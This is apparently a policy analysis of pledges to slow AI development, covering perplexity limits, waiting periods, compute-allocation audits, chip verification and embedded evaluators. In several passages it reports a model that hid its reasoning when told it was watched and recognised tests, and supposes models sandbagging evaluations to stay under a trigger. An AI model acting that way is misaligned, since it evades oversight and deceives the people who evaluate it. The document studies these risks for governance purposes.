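Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/32. The average of the two logarithms is about −2.08, which is the logarithm of 1/8, so the perplexity is 8. On average, the model did as well as one choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would score 1.

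OpenAI reports log-perplexity, the same quantity before the exponential. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
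| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but probably "transformative" |

At the last level, the model's prediction of the next token would be about as uncertain as a coin toss. The scores are probably this low because the test text is computer code, which is more predictable than most prose.

Pachocki favours perplexity as a measure because it has lasted. Ordinary tests become useless once models get nearly everything right, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity through every generation of models. Perplexity also reflects improvements in pretraining, whether people or AI systems discovered them. A cap on compute would miss many of these improvements, because better algorithms let a developer build a stronger model with the same number of chips. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee, speaking personally, made this point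 in favour of perplexity.

### Why two scores may not be comparable

Developers use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and the number of tokens affects a model's perplexity. Suppose two models each assign a total probability of 1 in 4,096 to the same 16-byte passage. The first model's tokeniser cuts it into four tokens, so its perplexity is the fourth root of 4,096, or 8. The second model's tokeniser cuts it into six, so its perplexity is the sixth root, or 4. The models predicted the passage equally well, but only the second developer would break a rule that no model's perplexity may fall below 5.

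Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens solves this problem. A probability of 1 in 4,096 is 12 bits of uncertainty, or 0.75 bits per byte for both models. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested that developers might need to report bits per byte for this reason.

They would also need a common test text. A model can score better on repetitive code than on poetry without being more intelligent, and its score also depends on how closely the text resembles its training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes OpenAI's test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training. Keeping the text secret makes it harder for a model to memorise, but stops rivals from testing their models on it without OpenAI's help. Microsoft received that help and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819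 for its MAI-2 Base model. The score is directly comparable because Microsoft used the same text and tokeniser, but Suleyman called this access a special case. A neutral body could hold a secret text and test every developer's models on it.

Scores from a single company can raise similar doubts. OpenAI changed its tokeniser after GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published chart may not correct for the change. OpenAI also admits that there is little test text.

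### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Before answering a question, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, and it can do better by writing more of them. The perplexity test measures the model's immediate guess at each token of an existing text, so the model cannot write out steps first.

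The omission is large enough to undermine a limit based on perplexity alone. As thezvi reads the chart, perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other work after pretraining. A limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed most of that progress.

Pachocki lists another problem, that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, so nobody could tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model could help someone build a weapon. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low score does not prove accuracy.

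The other difficulty is that some of the text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. Suppose the lowest achievable log-perplexity, the floor, were 0.60. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove three eighths of the avoidable error, and the next fall of the same size, to 0.64, would remove three fifths of what was left. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would permit ever larger leaps. The steps between limits should therefore shrink, but a drafter who doesn't know the floor can't calculate by how much.

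Pachocki does not name the "other measurements" he would add, but he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate new models, how to look for flaws in the argument that a model is safe, and how much to disclose. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The need for a successor is plausible, since 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that when testers told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, the model wrote down much less of it.

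The proposal does not yet pass the four tests. Business Standard noted that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date for it to take effect. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has been assigned to verify the milestone. The milestone may be the harder half of the proposal to define, because a company could describe almost any new monitoring tool as a "successor". A stricter version might require the tool to catch 95 per cent of the sabotage attempts that an outside evaluator had planted.

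Developers could begin by publishing their scores, as thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to do. Anthropic may have had a legal reason to wait, because its recent stock market listing put it in a quiet period until 14 December. If a rival had promised to accept a limit provided that Anthropic published by 1 December, Anthropic might have missed the deadline even if it wanted the limit. A drafter should therefore check whether the party that must act first is free to do so in time.

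### A composite index

A forum proposal from November 2026 used a broader measure. It called for 25 per cent of compute to go to safety once a model reached 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, calculates the index by combining a model's results on many tests into one number, so the index can reflect improvements from longer reasoning.

The pledge would have to specify the edition of the index. If Epoch added new tests and every score rose by three points, a model at 203 would reach 206 and trigger the pledge even though the model itself had not changed. The pledge would also have to state how long the model may reason during the tests, since more time can raise the score, and how to treat a result whose margin of error includes the threshold.

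The condition would also need to specify whose model has to reach 205. If each developer must act when its own model does, this is an ordinary capability trigger. If the first model to reach 205 binds everyone, the other developers depend on that model's developer, which might keep it secret. The 25 per cent would also need a stated base, as OpenAI's 20 per cent did.

A model might also keep its composite index score below the trigger by deliberately doing badly on tests it recognises. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Perplexity may avoid this problem, because a model that has only been through pretraining seems less likely to do badly on purpose when predicting ordinary code. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining and stop before they cross a limit, but the index describes the finished model more fully. A limit that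 applied when either measure reached its threshold would be harder to evade than one that used only one of them.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would choose thresholds tied more directly to the danger. They would first specify how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers exceeded that level, incentives would steer resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They argue that this would require preparation, including more transparency about automated research. A government that chose a threshold before it could measure the automation would not know when to act.

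### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This does not require anyone to rate models' intelligence on a common scale. The wait can also serve as the trigger for a pledge. For example, a company could promise to wait 60 days once its rival does.

The rule slows development more as self-improvement gets faster. Suppose each generation of models takes 30 days to build and needs the newest model's help. A developer could complete about 12 generations a year with no wait, about eight with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before each one, and about four with a 60-day wait. If each generation took 300 days, the 60-day wait would only reduce the yearly number from 1.2 to 1.0. This fits Amodei's comparison, reported by Freedom Bunker, of the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The rule would have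 less effect if older models could provide most of the help.

A period of days is easy to count, but its start can be ambiguous. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic's 14-day period begins "after training each model that advances the frontier". Developers train models in stages, and a partly trained version might help with research for weeks before training officially ends. A company might also claim that its best model yet did not advance the frontier, because a rival had a better one.

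Someone must also decide what counts as exempt safety work. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could qualify, even though it would also make the model better at building its successor. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge such cases but did not say whether anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs use the new model. Outsiders therefore can't yet confirm that Anthropic follows its own rule.

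Outsiders have even less evidence when a company delays something it never announced. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run. Tech Trenches still believes the company delayed something, because its October share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

### Who declares the trigger met

Letting the promisor judge whether the condition has been met costs the least, but the promisor is usually the most biased judge and may not know what its rivals are doing. Requiring it to publish its reasons by a fixed date would help, since outsiders could at least dispute them.

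A government agency can demand evidence that rivals would never show each other, but it can also misuse its power or fail to do its job. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. A court can limit this danger. Under a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have needed to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, Tech Trenches reports. Even with these exact thresholds, the judge would have to rule on a prediction of harm.

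An evaluator embedded in a company is better placed to check facts such as a test score or the date on which staff first used a model. thezvi regards embedded evaluators as a partial answer to who decides whether a company's risk assessment is good enough. It may be wise to limit them to checking facts and have an agency or a panel judge questions such as whether a risk is acceptable.

A panel needs a voting rule that depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another.

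| Votes needed to declare the trigger met | Chance of declaring it wrongly | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 48.8% |

A developer that would lose heavily by pausing alone will want to require a unanimous vote, while someone more worried about missing a chance to slow down will want one vote to be enough. The figures overstate the panel's reliability if all three judges rely on data from the same company, because one false record could mislead them all.

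A pledge with two judges also needs a rule for when they disagree. If an evaluator finds that a rival has paused and an agency finds that it hasn't, the pledge could make one finding final or refer the question to a third judge. Without such a rule, the promisor can choose the finding it prefers.

Sometimes the judge can't reach an answer. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra's testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A pledge can keep such uncertainty from counting as permission by default if it states what happens when nobody declares the trigger met.

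A sensible default puts the burden of proof on whoever can supply the evidence. A pledge to pause if rivals pause should usually not take effect until the rivals' pause is confirmed, which gives rivals that want the pause a reason to admit inspectors. Under an escape clause, the safeguard should stay in place until the condition for dropping it is confirmed, because the promisor is the one that wants to be released. Neither default works well when the judge is slow, so a drafter can set a deadline after which a second judge takes over or a short provisional version of the promise begins.

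### A vague trigger rewritten

Take the promise "We will slow down if our competitors verifiably do the same." An invented Developer A could rewrite it for two rivals, B and C, as follows:

- **Promise.** From 1 May 2027 to 30 April 2028, Developer A will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research until 60 days after registering it.
- **Trigger.** By 1 April 2027, Developers B and C both adopt this rule for the same period and give the evaluator access to records of how they use their models.
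- **Definitions.** A new frontier model is one that scores higher than all of the developer's earlier models on a named edition of an index. The developer must register each new model, including partly trained versions, before staff first use it for research.
- **Judge.** A named evaluator announces by 15 April whether B and C have met the trigger. It also rules on which work counts as capabilities research.
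- **Silence.** If the evaluator announces nothing by then, Developer A observes a 14-day wait from 1 May until the evaluator decides, or until 30 June if it never does.
- **Exit.** If the evaluator finds that B or C has broken the rule, Developer A may stop observing it 30 days later.

This version passes all four tests, provided that the evaluator publishes its findings and outsiders trust it. But it promises less than "slow down", which could cover chip purchases, hiring and the size of training runs. The new text covers only one use of new models, so Developer B could follow it exactly and still speed up by doubling its stock of chips.

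## Checking what a company does with its compute

Suppose Developer B's rivals also want a limit on its compute, and it replies that "capabilities research now takes 20 per cent of our compute". A rival that has promised to slow down when Developer B reaches that figure needs to know whether the claim is true. The evidence is in Developer B's job records, which it has good commercial reasons to keep secret.

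*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the check into two tasks. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see is divided among uses as the company claims, which is mostly bookkeeping. They must also confirm that the company is using no other compute, which means searching for facilities it may not have disclosed.

Lifland argues that almost any rule meant to slow AI development depends on checking what companies do with their compute, even if the rule isn't about compute. For instance, a law that requires certain safeguards also has to stop companies without them from training large models, and enforcing that ban requires knowing what every data centre is being used for. Anthropic's 14-day wait is hard to verify for the same reason, since an auditor who sees only part of the company's compute can't confirm that the new model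 wasn't used for capabilities research.

### From job records to a published share

A week after Lifland's post, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described the bookkeeping in four steps. A company logs its work, classifies it, publishes the totals and has an auditor verify them.

The log is a database with an entry for every workload, meaning every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry records the chip type, the GPU-hours, the time, and details that depend on the kind of work.

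| Kind of work | User recorded | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; links to the agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents it started |
| Running models for customers | API key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the exchange feeds into training |
| Running models for staff | API key | The same, with links to any AI research jobs launched |
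| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and a link to the work under watch |

An API key is the credential that software uses to reach a model. Some customers' contracts forbid the developer to keep their text, so the log has no transcript for them. The links between jobs matter because AI agents can launch experiments themselves. An auditor who finds an unexplained experiment can follow the links back to the person or agent that started it.

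The company then has to add up hours from different chips. Dean and Larsen suggest a common unit such as the "H100-equivalent", after a widely used NVIDIA chip. The conversion rate can change the result considerably, for example if a company serves its customers on 80,000 older chips and does all its capabilities research on 10,000 newer ones.

| One newer chip counts as | Share of compute for capabilities research |
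|---|---|
| 1 older chip | 11.1% |
| 2 older chips | 20.0% |
| 3 older chips | 27.3% |

No single conversion rate between chips is correct for every purpose, because a new chip may be three times as fast as an old one at one kind of calculation and less than twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion rates along with the totals. That would let a rival redo the sum, though a matching pledge would work better if both companies had agreed on the rates in advance. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) similarly argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes in laws that apply above a certain cost or amount of compute. They want standards that different companies and countries apply in the same way.

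Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company also estimates how much compute stood idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet switched on. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented splits, one for a company developing at full speed and one for a company that is pacing.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Pacing |
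|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to their headline figures of 66 per cent without pacing and 20 per cent with it. The 1 per cent in the right-hand column is their total of 20 minus the 19 for research. Customer use counts partly towards the total because a company can train its next model on the conversations. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a stricter rule under which companies would not train on data from their customers' use or buy AI-generated data from outside.

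A pledge that limits the share of compute used for capabilities should specify whether idle compute counts toward the total. The pacing company in the table devotes 20 per cent of all its compute to capabilities, but 7 per cent is idle, so the share of compute in use is 21.5 per cent. The company would meet a 20 per cent limit only if idle compute were counted.

Dean and Larsen imagine a public report every two weeks containing the split, the method, the auditor's unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects the company had classed as harmless to the pace of development, picked at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

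The random sample could help detect wrongly classed projects. If a tenth of the compute in that class really belonged to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96 per cent of the time. If only a fiftieth did, one report would include such a project about 45 per cent of the time, and four successive reports would do so about 91 per cent of the time. Someone would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description of it.

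Dean and Larsen would start by putting the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible to a document that carries real liability, such as the company's financial disclosures. They think this would prompt a good deal of checking inside the company, because a chief executive and board who are liable for a number will want to be sure it is right. It would not stop executives who were willing to lie, or a conspiracy among staff that the executives knew nothing about.

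The last step is the audit. Companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones CNA lists do not include accounts of compute use, so a company could meet all of them without showing its auditor a job log.

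Audit firms also need rules. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a permanent role for outside overseers in the deployment of AI, but leaves open how to accredit them, control their conflicts of interest and decide who is liable for mistakes. Alvarez & Marsal helped design the compute safeguards of G42, the Emirati company that received American chips, and warns readers that it has an interest in the proposal. Its experience still shows that companies already pay outsiders to help control how advanced chips are used.

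### What an error of 6 per cent would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that wants to go faster than its limit allows has a strong reason to underreport, and the method relies heavily on records the company keeps. Logs may be incomplete, some research may take place on compute outside the company, and reviewers may misclassify work. Dean and Larsen worry most about the last two problems, because a company can drift into them without anyone explicitly lying. They want the company to state in each report that it does neither.

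With further measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to "~6%, even under significant adversarial pressure". The summary doesn't specify whether this means 6 percentage points or 6 per cent of the reported figure, which matters for a company near its limit. If the limit is 20 per cent and the company reports 19, the true figure could be as high as 25 per cent on the first reading and about 20.1 per cent on the second.

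| Meaning of "6 per cent" | Highest true share behind a report of 19% | Highest report that guarantees a true share within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Relative to the reported figure | 20.1% | 18.8% |

The 6 per cent error seems more likely to be in percentage points. The main danger is that capabilities research is counted in another category, and a company at its limit has four times as much compute in the other categories as in capabilities. An error of 6 points would mean that auditors had missed capabilities research making up 7.5 per cent of the compute that appears to be in those other categories. A relative error of 6 per cent would be only 1.2 points, so they could miss no more than 1.5 per cent, which would be difficult if the company were trying to mislead them. Until the figure is defined, a drafter would be wise to assume the larger error.

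If each reported figure could be off by up to 6 percentage points, the audit could confirm a large change but not a small difference. A reported fall from 66 per cent to 20 would still be a true fall of 34 points if the first figure were 6 points too high and the second 6 points too low. But if one developer reported 20 per cent and its rival 24, the audit couldn't show which developer's true share was larger.

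A pledge can allow for audit error by using three zones. If the limit is 20 per cent and the audit has a margin of error of 6 points, a reported figure of up to 14 per cent would count as compliance and one above 26 per cent as a breach. For anything in between, the auditor would have to gather more evidence. Companies would dislike the 14 per cent threshold, because an honest company would have to give up 6 points of permitted research to be clearly compliant. This would give them a reason to pay for better audits, since halving the error would return 3 of those points.

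The size of the error also affects how much time a slowdown gains. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that a limit of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement by AI systems, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. If the true share were 21 per cent, the company would have 40 per cent more compute for capabilities than the limit allowed, and the delay would presumably be shorter.

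Percentages alone also don't show growth in total compute. If a company cuts capabilities research from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent, that research will be back to its original amount of compute once the company's total has grown 3.3 times. This takes about 21 months if the total doubles every year. Reporting total GPU-hours as well as percentages would let rivals anticipate this, and a pledge could limit GPU-hours as well as the share.

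Such a report would have been useful during Anthropic's winter delay. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, and the staffing figures don't show what happened to the chips that would have pretrained the next model.

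Lifland warns that if a company delays training runs but keeps improving its methods, it builds up a "software overhang". The next run could then bring a sudden jump in capabilities, and a rival might steal the unused improvements in the meantime. Comparing a report from before November with one from December would show whether Anthropic's capabilities research had shrunk or only changed form.

### Which work counts as capabilities research

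The calculation depends on separating compute that advances capabilities from compute that doesn't, which researchers find hard to do. Dean and Larsen count any compute with a positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also makes models safer. The clear cases are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with any of these. They concede that many other cases are unclear. They think the exact boundary matters little, as long as a company can't use the uncounted compute to make large gains in capability.

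*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. First, restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restrictions should still do so when companies relabel or adjust their work to fall outside the definition. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition, even when they disagree about how useful a particular project is.

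A very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does, meets all three requirements. But Westover and Sheffield would exempt some safety work and some product development. Companies could then spend the freed compute on making models safer, and the public would keep its access to AI, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions if disputes about them became unmanageable. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities research than miss a harmful one, and they would not worry much about projects that use little compute.

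This preference can hold back safety research. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning might expose a model that was deceiving its users, but it could also pick out good examples for training a better model. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, work on the tool counts as capabilities research. Suppose a company spends 17 per cent of its compute on pure capabilities work and 6 per cent on mixed projects like this one. If the limit is 20 per cent, it has to cut 3 percentage points. Its managers may well take them all from the mixed projects, which would then shrink by half. Casper and colleagues want accounting rules that don't discourage responsible work on risk, but a strict version of this rule could discourage it.

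In August the AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results and nearly all the code. An auditor would check only that they had published. A company would have little reason to use this compute to improve capabilities, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

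The drawback is that the most relevant safety experiments use a company's latest models and methods, which it would not want to publish. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold certain details. It would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent of compute, low enough to do little harm if a company spent it all on capabilities instead, and raise it to perhaps 25 per cent if the arrangement worked.

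Safety research would still improve models even if it were published. In modelling one version of its plan, the AI Futures Project assumed that companies would use 70 per cent of their compute for customers, 25 per cent for published safety research and 5 per cent for capabilities. It also assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent used for them directly. The effective share for capabilities would therefore be about 10 per cent, twice the declared share. The size of this effect is assumed rather than measured, but it suggests that even a well-enforced limit may restrict capabilities less than it appears to.

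IFP, an American think tank, would restrict only the riskiest automated research, so companies could continue ordinary research by people. But auditors would have to determine how much of each project an AI system had done, which is harder than determining whether the project improves models. The links in Dean and Larsen's log would give auditors a starting point, because they record whether an agent started a job.

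The strict rule and the publication rule could also work together, with mixed research counting against the limit until the company published it. A company that valued a project mainly for safety would lose little by publishing it, while one that wanted to keep the project secret would use up part of its allowance.

### Compute that nobody has declared

A company can report accurately on its declared chips and still understate the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research, if it has other chips it hasn't declared. Suppose a foreign developer declares 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them for capabilities research, so it reports 20 per cent. If it also has 15,000 undeclared chips that do only capabilities research, the true share is 35,000 out of 115,000, or about 30 per cent. Auditors could check every job on the declared chips without discovering this.

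This problem is much greater when the trigger actor is abroad. An American court can question an American developer's suppliers, landlords and accountants, but a foreign developer's government may help it keep a site secret. Anyone relying on a foreign developer's promise therefore needs evidence from outside the company.

Compute is a good thing to monitor because advanced AI requires so many specialised chips. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the few aspects of AI development that outsiders can verify now or could verify soon. Inspectors can measure compute, and few companies have enough to matter. According to the brief, compute is also politically contested, since some countries already restrict exports of the hardware.

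Much of the current work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposed that software built into AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and an inspector could later test whether the records explained the snapshots. Governments would also track the supply of chips so nobody could assemble a large number in secret. The scheme needs all three parts. For example, a snapshot is useless if inspectors don't know about the chip it is on.

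Two longer studies followed in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, set out six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one would not defeat the rest. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology had yet to be built or tested under pressure. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and co-authors, examined how states could verify several kinds of agreement.

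In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned these ideas into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing chips by combining supply records, mandatory reports, power data, tips from insiders and inspections. New chips would be easier to track, because few companies can make them.

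Inspectors can use supply records to work out how many chips are unaccounted for. If manufacturers sold a million chips into a country, and its companies declare 950,000 and can prove that they scrapped 30,000, then 20,000 are missing. Inspectors would know how many chips to look for, but not whether they are in a warehouse, in another country or in an undeclared data centre. This check also needs the manufacturers' cooperation. American records would not cover chips that a Chinese company made for the Chinese market, which is one reason why the MIRI paper proposes that China help run the system.

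The proposed treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the upper threshold and about two weeks to reach the lower one. The limit on group size would therefore prevent any one permitted group from carrying out a forbidden run, but it would not prevent every run that needs approval.

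Power use and satellite images can help find the large sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with the rest of the server and the cooling. At that rate, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which requires a substantial grid connection or a power station, along with rows of cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. A thousand chips need 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories use. A data centre big enough for frontier training is a large industrial building, though Anthropic may be right that a training run is easier to conceal than a missile silo.

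Images and power data don't show what the chips are doing. A site that serves customers may look much like one that trains models. To tell them apart, the MIRI researchers would initially give inspectors continuous physical access. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later reduce the need for visits and let more chips stay in use.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it can establish | State in early December 2026 |
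|---|---|---|
| Supply records | Roughly how many chips a country or company should have | Usable now, with gaps |
| Satellite images and power data | Where the large sites are | Usable now |
| Inspection | How many chips a site has and, with access to records, what they run | Usable now if the host agrees |
| Devices that record network traffic | Which jobs ran on declared chips | Designs and early pilots |
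| Snapshots saved by the chips | What a chip was training | Proposal |
| Mathematical proofs about training | How much compute a declared run used | Early research |

David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a lack of technology makes a pause on training more expensive but does not rule it out. The writer, who disclaims any expertise, judged on 1 December that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training that took effect now would therefore probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted uses.

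*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that when states expect each other to cheat, even verified coarse figures, such as the split between training and inference, reveal too little to prevent covert development. A country might keep to its 20 per cent limit and use that 20 per cent for the project its rival fears most. The objection is weaker for a pledge between two American companies, where the aim is to slow both down by a similar amount and a court can punish false statements. If a pledge depends on what a foreign developer does, whoever makes it may need to know which models that developer is training as well as how much compute they use.

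### What a check reveals to rivals

More detailed evidence exposes more secrets. Even a two-week summary could help a competitor, since a sudden rise in capabilities research might mean that a major training run had begun. The auditor would see far more, including code, datasets and some customers' conversations. Developers that compete for the same customers and staff will not share this information with each other, and governments will not share it with foreign governments.

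ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR, an outside reviewer, sensitive data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed a lot from the published version of the review. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

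His second reason is a problem for full transparency, because publishing evidence about a race could speed the race up. It applies less to compute, because a rival can decide whether a trigger has been met from the share, the total and an auditor's assurance, without knowing which experiments worked.

The auditor needs a way to trust the company's records without taking them away. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes using devices called network taps to record the data that passes between a company's machines. The company would keep the recordings and give the auditor only a signed hash of each one, a short code calculated from the file. Nobody can work out the file from a well-designed hash, but if the company later altered the recording, the hash would no longer match.

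*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains that the verifier could afterwards pick some recordings at random and require the company to open them in a secure evaluation environment. Machines there would check the recordings and release only an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as "these jobs were inference". Because the company had to hand over the hashes before it knew which recordings the verifier would pick, it could not alter incriminating ones undetected. Different kinds of machine would repeat the calculations, so that a flaw in one could not decide the result. Staff would keep the environment disconnected from outside networks and wipe its memory.

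Such an environment could serve as a neutral site where neither a company nor its rival controls the equipment. The design uses several kinds of hardware because each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment. The working paper presents the design as a first version for critics to look for flaws in on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory, so any date for its use between hostile states would be a guess.

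Confidential computing is closer to ordinary commercial use. Some chips can run a program in an isolated area and issue a signed statement of which program ran, without exposing the data. Companies could use this, for example, to show that an approved classifier had sorted their job logs. But everyone has to trust the chip's maker, and the Chinese government might not accept an American manufacturer's signature even if two American developers did. Researchers have also found ways that information can leak from the isolated areas.

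*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the goal of this research as making claims provable, such as the claim that certain compute runs only inference. One way to test that claim is to repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results may not match exactly even if the company is honest. The verifier has to allow for these small differences, but not for differences so large that a different model would pass.

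With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer would not have to hand over the work at all. Such a proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose using these proofs to verify the amount of compute used in training. They point out that rules based on training compute currently depend on developers' own reports, because there is no technical way to verify a training run. If their method became practical, a developer could prove that a run stayed within an agreed limit while keeping its model and data secret. The proof would cover only the runs that the developer submitted, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips.

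## Checking conduct from inside companies and between governments

Training records can show when a run started, but not whether the company had planned to start it two months earlier. Someone working in the company's offices might learn that from old schedules or from colleagues. Rivals and governments have to rely on evaluators, employees and official documents for facts of this kind.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

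Amodei and Altman both promised in September 2026 to give evaluators access like an employee's, and in October METR described what that might involve. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that people experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

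Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. It gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the internal design of the models). It fears that the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share the architecture, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

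Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and the METR team has the widest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.

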